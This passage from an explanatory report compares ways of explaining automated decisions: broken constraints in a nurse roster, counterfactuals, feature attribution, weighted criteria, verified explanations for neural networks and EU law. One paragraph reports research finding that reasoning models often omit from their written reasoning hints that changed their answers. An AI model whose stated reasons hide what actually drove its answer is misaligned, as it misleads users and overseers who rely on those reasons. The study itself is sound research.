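| A reason that doesn't rule out Cem | "Ben is not on leave and is within the weekly cap on hours." |
| Broken constraints | "Cem has no intensive-care certificate and has Friday's day shift." |
| Broken constraints after a delay | The same message, 20 seconds later |

The program would choose the reply only after a person objects, so the people who object should be similar in all four groups. The researchers should keep everyone who objects in the analysis, including those who ignore the reply.

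If the message about Ben's leave and hours persuaded people as much as the broken constraints did, the content of the reason would matter less than having one. The delayed message would test whether storing the reasons in advance helps. Some participants should have a time limit, because a delay matters most when time is short.

The recommendation should be wrong in about half of the cases designed to provoke objections. In some of these, the reason for not choosing Cem would be false because the records omit his certificate, and nothing else would prevent him from working. In others, the reason would be true but Ben would be ill, so the participant would have to reject both Ben and Cem and ask Ana to move her leave. Participants would need a way to discover the problem, such as a staff file or a message from Ben that takes some effort to open. Adding easier cases, in which most people would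 agree with the system, would keep its overall accuracy realistic.

The researchers would mainly measure how often participants keep a correct recommendation and how often they abandon an incorrect one for a plan that works. They should also record whether participants open the file or message that reveals the error. If explaining the broken constraints raised acceptance of correct and incorrect recommendations equally, the explanations would be persuasive but wouldn't help people tell them apart.

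Such a study would have to be large. With 240 people, Mishra and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points in overall accuracy between the two halves of their sample. But each participant saw only about four pieces of incorrect advice, so there was much less data on how people handle errors. A study of objections would also have to exclude every case in which the participant agreed with the system.

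Showing the reasons with the recommendation can stop people from objecting, so testing this would require a separate experiment. The program would have to assign participants to groups before they saw the recommendation, and the researchers would have to compare everyone's final rosters, including those of people who never objected.

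## How does the method compare with other explanations of automated decisions?

A customer whose bank refuses her a loan and a head nurse who can't assign Cem to Friday night both want to know why they can't have what they asked for. The ward's system can list the constraints that assigning Cem would break because someone wrote them down. The bank may use a model trained on past loans, which consists of numbers that a program adjusted until the predictions fitted the data, so there is no written rule that the customer breaks.

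Other kinds of explanation need different information and answer different questions:

| Explanation | What it needs | Question it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraints | Written constraints | Why can't I have Cem? | Offers no reason if the alternative is feasible, unless the system adds a cost bound |
| Counterfactual | A model to rerun and a measure of how big a change is | What would have to differ? | The smallest change may be one the user can't make |
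| Feature attribution | The model's outputs and a baseline to compare with | How much did each fact count? | Doesn't show which changes would be enough |
| Weighted criteria | A score for each option on each criterion, and weights | Why does this option rank higher? | The weights it cites may not have decided the ranking |
| Goals met | A list of goals and the options that meet them | What is good about this option? | May treat a legal requirement as one goal among many |

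### What would have to differ?

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision by the smallest change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. The recipient can use the explanation to understand the decision, contest it or try for a better result next time, without needing to understand how the model works.

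Suppose the bank's model considers whether an applicant has a steady job, a clean payment record and some savings, and in effect approves anyone with at least two of the three. The customer has savings but no steady job and has missed a payment, so the model refuses her. She would have got the loan with either a steady job or a clean record, so she has two smallest counterfactuals.

With three yes-or-no facts, the system can count the changes. Real applications also include amounts and durations, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that such features rarely have comparable scales. Someone has to decide whether earning 2,000 more is a bigger change than staying in a job for another year, and that choice affects which explanation the customer sees.

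*Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, 2021) applied the idea to systems that compute a best plan. In its example, a patient with an appointment in three months asks why it can't be next month. The system answers that the patient's acuity score, a measure of urgency, was 3, and that a score of 5 would have brought the appointment forward. It finds this answer by looking for the smallest change to a weight in the objective function that would make the patient's alternative the best plan.

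When the weight applies to a single yes-or-no choice, the answer is

c̄ = c + Δ

where c is the present weight, c̄ is the weight that would change the decision, and Δ is how much worse the best plan becomes if it has to grant the user's wish. On the ward, Δ is the 110 by which Ana's roster scores worse than Ben's. The formula therefore puts the threshold for the penalty on turning down Ben's request at 150, the same as comparing the two rosters directly.

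The calculation takes one extra run of the solver. Its result holds for a full roster if the penalty applies only to Ben's request. Raising the penalty then adds the same amount to every roster that turns him down and nothing to the others, so no third roster can become better than the two being compared. If the same penalty applies to all the nurses' requests, a third roster could become better than both.

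The appointment example is harder because the acuity score multiplies the length of the wait. Korikov and colleagues prove that if one score is high enough to bring the appointment forward, every higher score is too. The system can therefore test the score in the middle of the range, discard half the range, and repeat. With 1,000 possible scores, this takes about ten rounds.

Explaining a recommendation by changes to the weights can't show why Cem isn't on the shift, because no such change would give him a certificate. That method requires an alternative that is feasible but worse than the recommendation. The 2006 naval module offers no explanation in that case, so a rostering system could use both.

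Korikov and colleagues also change only the weight of the person asking, which protects other people's data. Their method assumes the person knows what the weight means. A patient who doesn't know how the hospital arrived at a score of 3 needs an explanation of the score first. A patient who does know can seek a second opinion or argue that the hospital shouldn't use acuity in this way.

Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, connect counterfactuals to broken constraints by loosening constraints instead of removing them. A minimal repair for "Ana instead" is to lift k2, Ana's leave. With their method, the head nurse could learn that Ana's leave needs to start on Saturday instead of Friday, which is easier to negotiate. Their program starts with the loosest version of every user constraint and tightens them one at a time,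 stopping before the constraints rule out every solution. But someone has to define the looser versions in advance, and the paper demonstrates the method only on a small problem, choosing a laptop.

### How much did each fact count?

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the result. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the customer's application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights in the sum as the explanation.

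SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing credit. It reveals the customer's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one changes the expected result. A fact's contribution is its average change over all the orders. The contributions add up to the difference between the customer's result and the average result.

Assume that each of the three facts is favourable for half of all applicants, independently of the others. The table gives the contributions for the bank's model and for a stricter model that approves only applicants with all three:

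| | Model that requires two of three | Model that requires all three |
|---|---|---|
| No steady job | −0.33 | −0.083 |
| Missed payment | −0.33 | −0.083 |
| Savings | +0.17 | +0.042 |
| What would get her the loan | Changing either of the first two | Changing both |

The contributions are in the same proportions in both columns. They are smaller in the second only because the stricter model approves fewer people on average. The customer can't tell from the proportions whether one change would be enough. Attribution is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the applicant's postcode.

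### Reasons for the recommendation

Bélanger and Martel (2006), in *Explanations for a Decision Support System Based on MCDA*, designed explanations for a Canadian military system that ranks plans by several weighted criteria. (MCDA stands for multicriterion decision aid.) One of their examples has three plans, with higher scores being better:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
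| First | 0.33 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 0.13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 0.54 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The system ranks plan 3 first, plan 2 second and plan 1 last. If a user asks why plan 3 is ahead of plan 2, the explanation is that plan 3 is better on a criterion with weight 0.54, while plan 2 is better on two criteria whose weights total only 0.46.

Those figures are correct, but they don't explain why plan 3 came first. The ranking method also penalises a plan for being far behind on any criterion. Plan 3 is two points behind plan 2 on the first criterion, which reduces its score against plan 2 from 0.54 to 0.38. Plan 2 scores 0.46 against plan 3, so plan 2 wins the direct comparison. Plan 3 leads overall only because it scores 0.87 against plan 1, while plan 2 scores 0.33. Without plan 1, the weakest of the three, plan 2 would come first.

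Bélanger and Martel acknowledge that their explanations for non-specialists are not completely reliable, and they hadn't validated them with users. Specialists could see the intermediate scores, which would reveal the problem.

One advantage of these explanations over a list of broken constraints is that they give the evidence on both sides. The naval module stores only reasons against the alternative, not against the recommendation. Ben's request for the night off is a reason not to choose him, but overriding it breaks no constraint, so the database would never include it. To give the head nurse a fair comparison, the system also has to list the preferences that its own roster leaves unmet.

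In *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, Fan and Toni (2022) explain a decision by the goals it meets, whereas the module gives no reasons in favour of the recommendation. In their example, a financial adviser recommends bonds because they meet the client's goals of stability and low risk. A longer version adds that bonds bring stability by providing a regular income and lower the risk by providing diversity. An argumentative explanation presents the reasoning as a dispute. One side claims that bonds are a good choice, the other questions whether they meet each goal, and the first side shows that they do.

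On the ward, such an explanation could be that Ben meets all four requirements. The head nurse could tell Ben this, but it does not explain why Ana is unsuitable. Treating requirements as goals becomes risky when no option meets them all. If Ben were unavailable on the original Friday, Ana would meet k1, k3 and k4, and Cem would meet k2 and k4. One of the paper's tests, which corresponds to Pareto optimality, accepts an option unless another meets all the same goals and at least one more. Cem would pass this test even without a certificate. The system should therefore exclude nurses who break a non-relaxable constraint before it compares goals.

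Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, look for reasons that both support the accepted conclusion and count against the rejected one. They adapt an example from a Dutch police system that identifies fraudulent webshops. If a customer withdraws a complaint, the withdrawal supports the conclusion that the complaint no longer needs investigating. It also undermines the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent, so it explains why the system accepts the first conclusion rather than the second. Cem's missing certificate counts against Cem but has no bearing on whether Ben is suitable, so it meets only one of Borg and Bex's two conditions.

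### Can a trained model supply the constraints?

The 2006 method's main limit is that it needs explicit constraints. A bank could use it for written rules, such as a minimum age, but not for the output of a trained model. Some trained models are a partial exception because a program can translate them into constraints.

For the refused customer, the program combines three things: the model's own calculations, the facts in her application, and the demand that the model approve her. They can't all hold, since the model refuses her. If the program keeps the calculations and the demand fixed, it can look for minimal conflicts and repairs among the facts, as it would for a roster:

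| | Model that requires two of three | Model that requires all three |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal conflicts | {no steady job, missed payment} | {no steady job}, {missed payment} |
| Minimal repairs | {no steady job}, {missed payment} | {no steady job, missed payment} |

Each conflict is a set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. Researchers call a conflict an abductive explanation and a repair a contrastive explanation. Unlike the SHAP figures, these sets show whether one change is enough. Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and others developed this approach, and Gupta and colleagues report their finding that each kind of explanation determines the other, as conflicts and repairs do.

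Providing the guarantee for neural networks takes a lot of computation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, note that checking whether one set of inputs is sufficient is NP-complete, and that finding a minimal set takes a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs. They reduce the work by merging neurons that behave alike, in a way that keeps explanations of the smaller network valid for the original.

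Two other recent papers show how far such methods reach. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use fast approximate checks to discard many inputs at once, then slower exact checks if the network is small enough. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse work from one check in the next. Both papers explain image classifiers, with these average times per image:

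| Network and task | Paper | Type of explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons, handwritten digits | Boumazouza and colleagues | Minimal | 14 seconds |
| Small convolutional network, traffic signs | Boumazouza and colleagues | Minimal | 138 seconds |
| Small residual network, everyday objects | Boumazouza and colleagues | Approximate | About 32 minutes |
| Network with 230,000 activations, everyday objects | De Palma and colleagues | Standard, not proved minimal | About 7 hours |
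| The same network | De Palma and colleagues | New type | Under 2 hours |

Exact methods ran out of time or memory on the residual network. The approximate explanations are still enough to guarantee the result, but they may contain pixels that don't matter. Boumazouza and colleagues report that their program could leave out an average of 476 of 1,024 pixels before a final clean-up step, and 241 with the full procedure. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the clean-up should only increase the number of pixels left out. Either way, the explanation contains more than half the image on average.

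The times for the largest network are averages over only three images. With the standard definition, the program couldn't distinguish the pixels that matter from those on which a check had timed out. The new type of explanation separates them, with an average of 467 pixels for which the program found a change in the model's answer and 266 that remained undecided.

These guarantees also cover only small changes to each pixel, so they don't establish what the model would do with a very different image. The largest network has about 17 million parameters, while large language models have billions, which is far too many for explanations of this kind. A loan model with 20 inputs is more realistic because it needs far fewer checks, and for some simpler types of classifier each explanation is quick to compute.

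### Is a broken constraint the real reason?

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is what produced the result. A stored violation is at least true of the system's model, which anyone can check by putting Cem on the shift and testing k1. But the solver may have discarded him for a different reason. It may have tested k3 first, or skipped rosters that included him because they couldn't improve on one it already had.

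The order of the tests rarely matters to the head nurse. She may care more about whether the constraint changed the outcome. Removing k1 alone would not have changed it, because k3 also rules Cem out.

Even with constraints k1 and k3 lifted, the system might not choose Cem. If he would cost 60 in overtime and Ben's roster costs 40, the system would still recommend Ben. "Cem has no certificate" would correctly explain why Cem can't work, but the head nurse would be wrong to conclude that Ben is working because Cem can't. The system can check for this by lifting both constraints and solving again. If the recommendation stays the same, it should tell her so.

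The model can also contain a violation that doesn't exist in reality, for example when Cem has passed his certificate but the records are out of date. Comparing the explanation with the solver would not reveal this error, because both use the same record.

The reasons a language model writes for its answer may not accurately describe the process that produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

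If a language model assessed loans, its stated reason could likewise be the customer's income even though something else in her file had changed the answer. Finding this out would require running the model many times on altered versions of the file. By contrast, one test is enough to confirm that Cem breaks k1. This advantage can disappear if a language model rewords the computed reason.

### What does EU law ask of an explanation?

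Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the person must receive a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual, might be. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, if they have legal or similarly significant effects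 that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.
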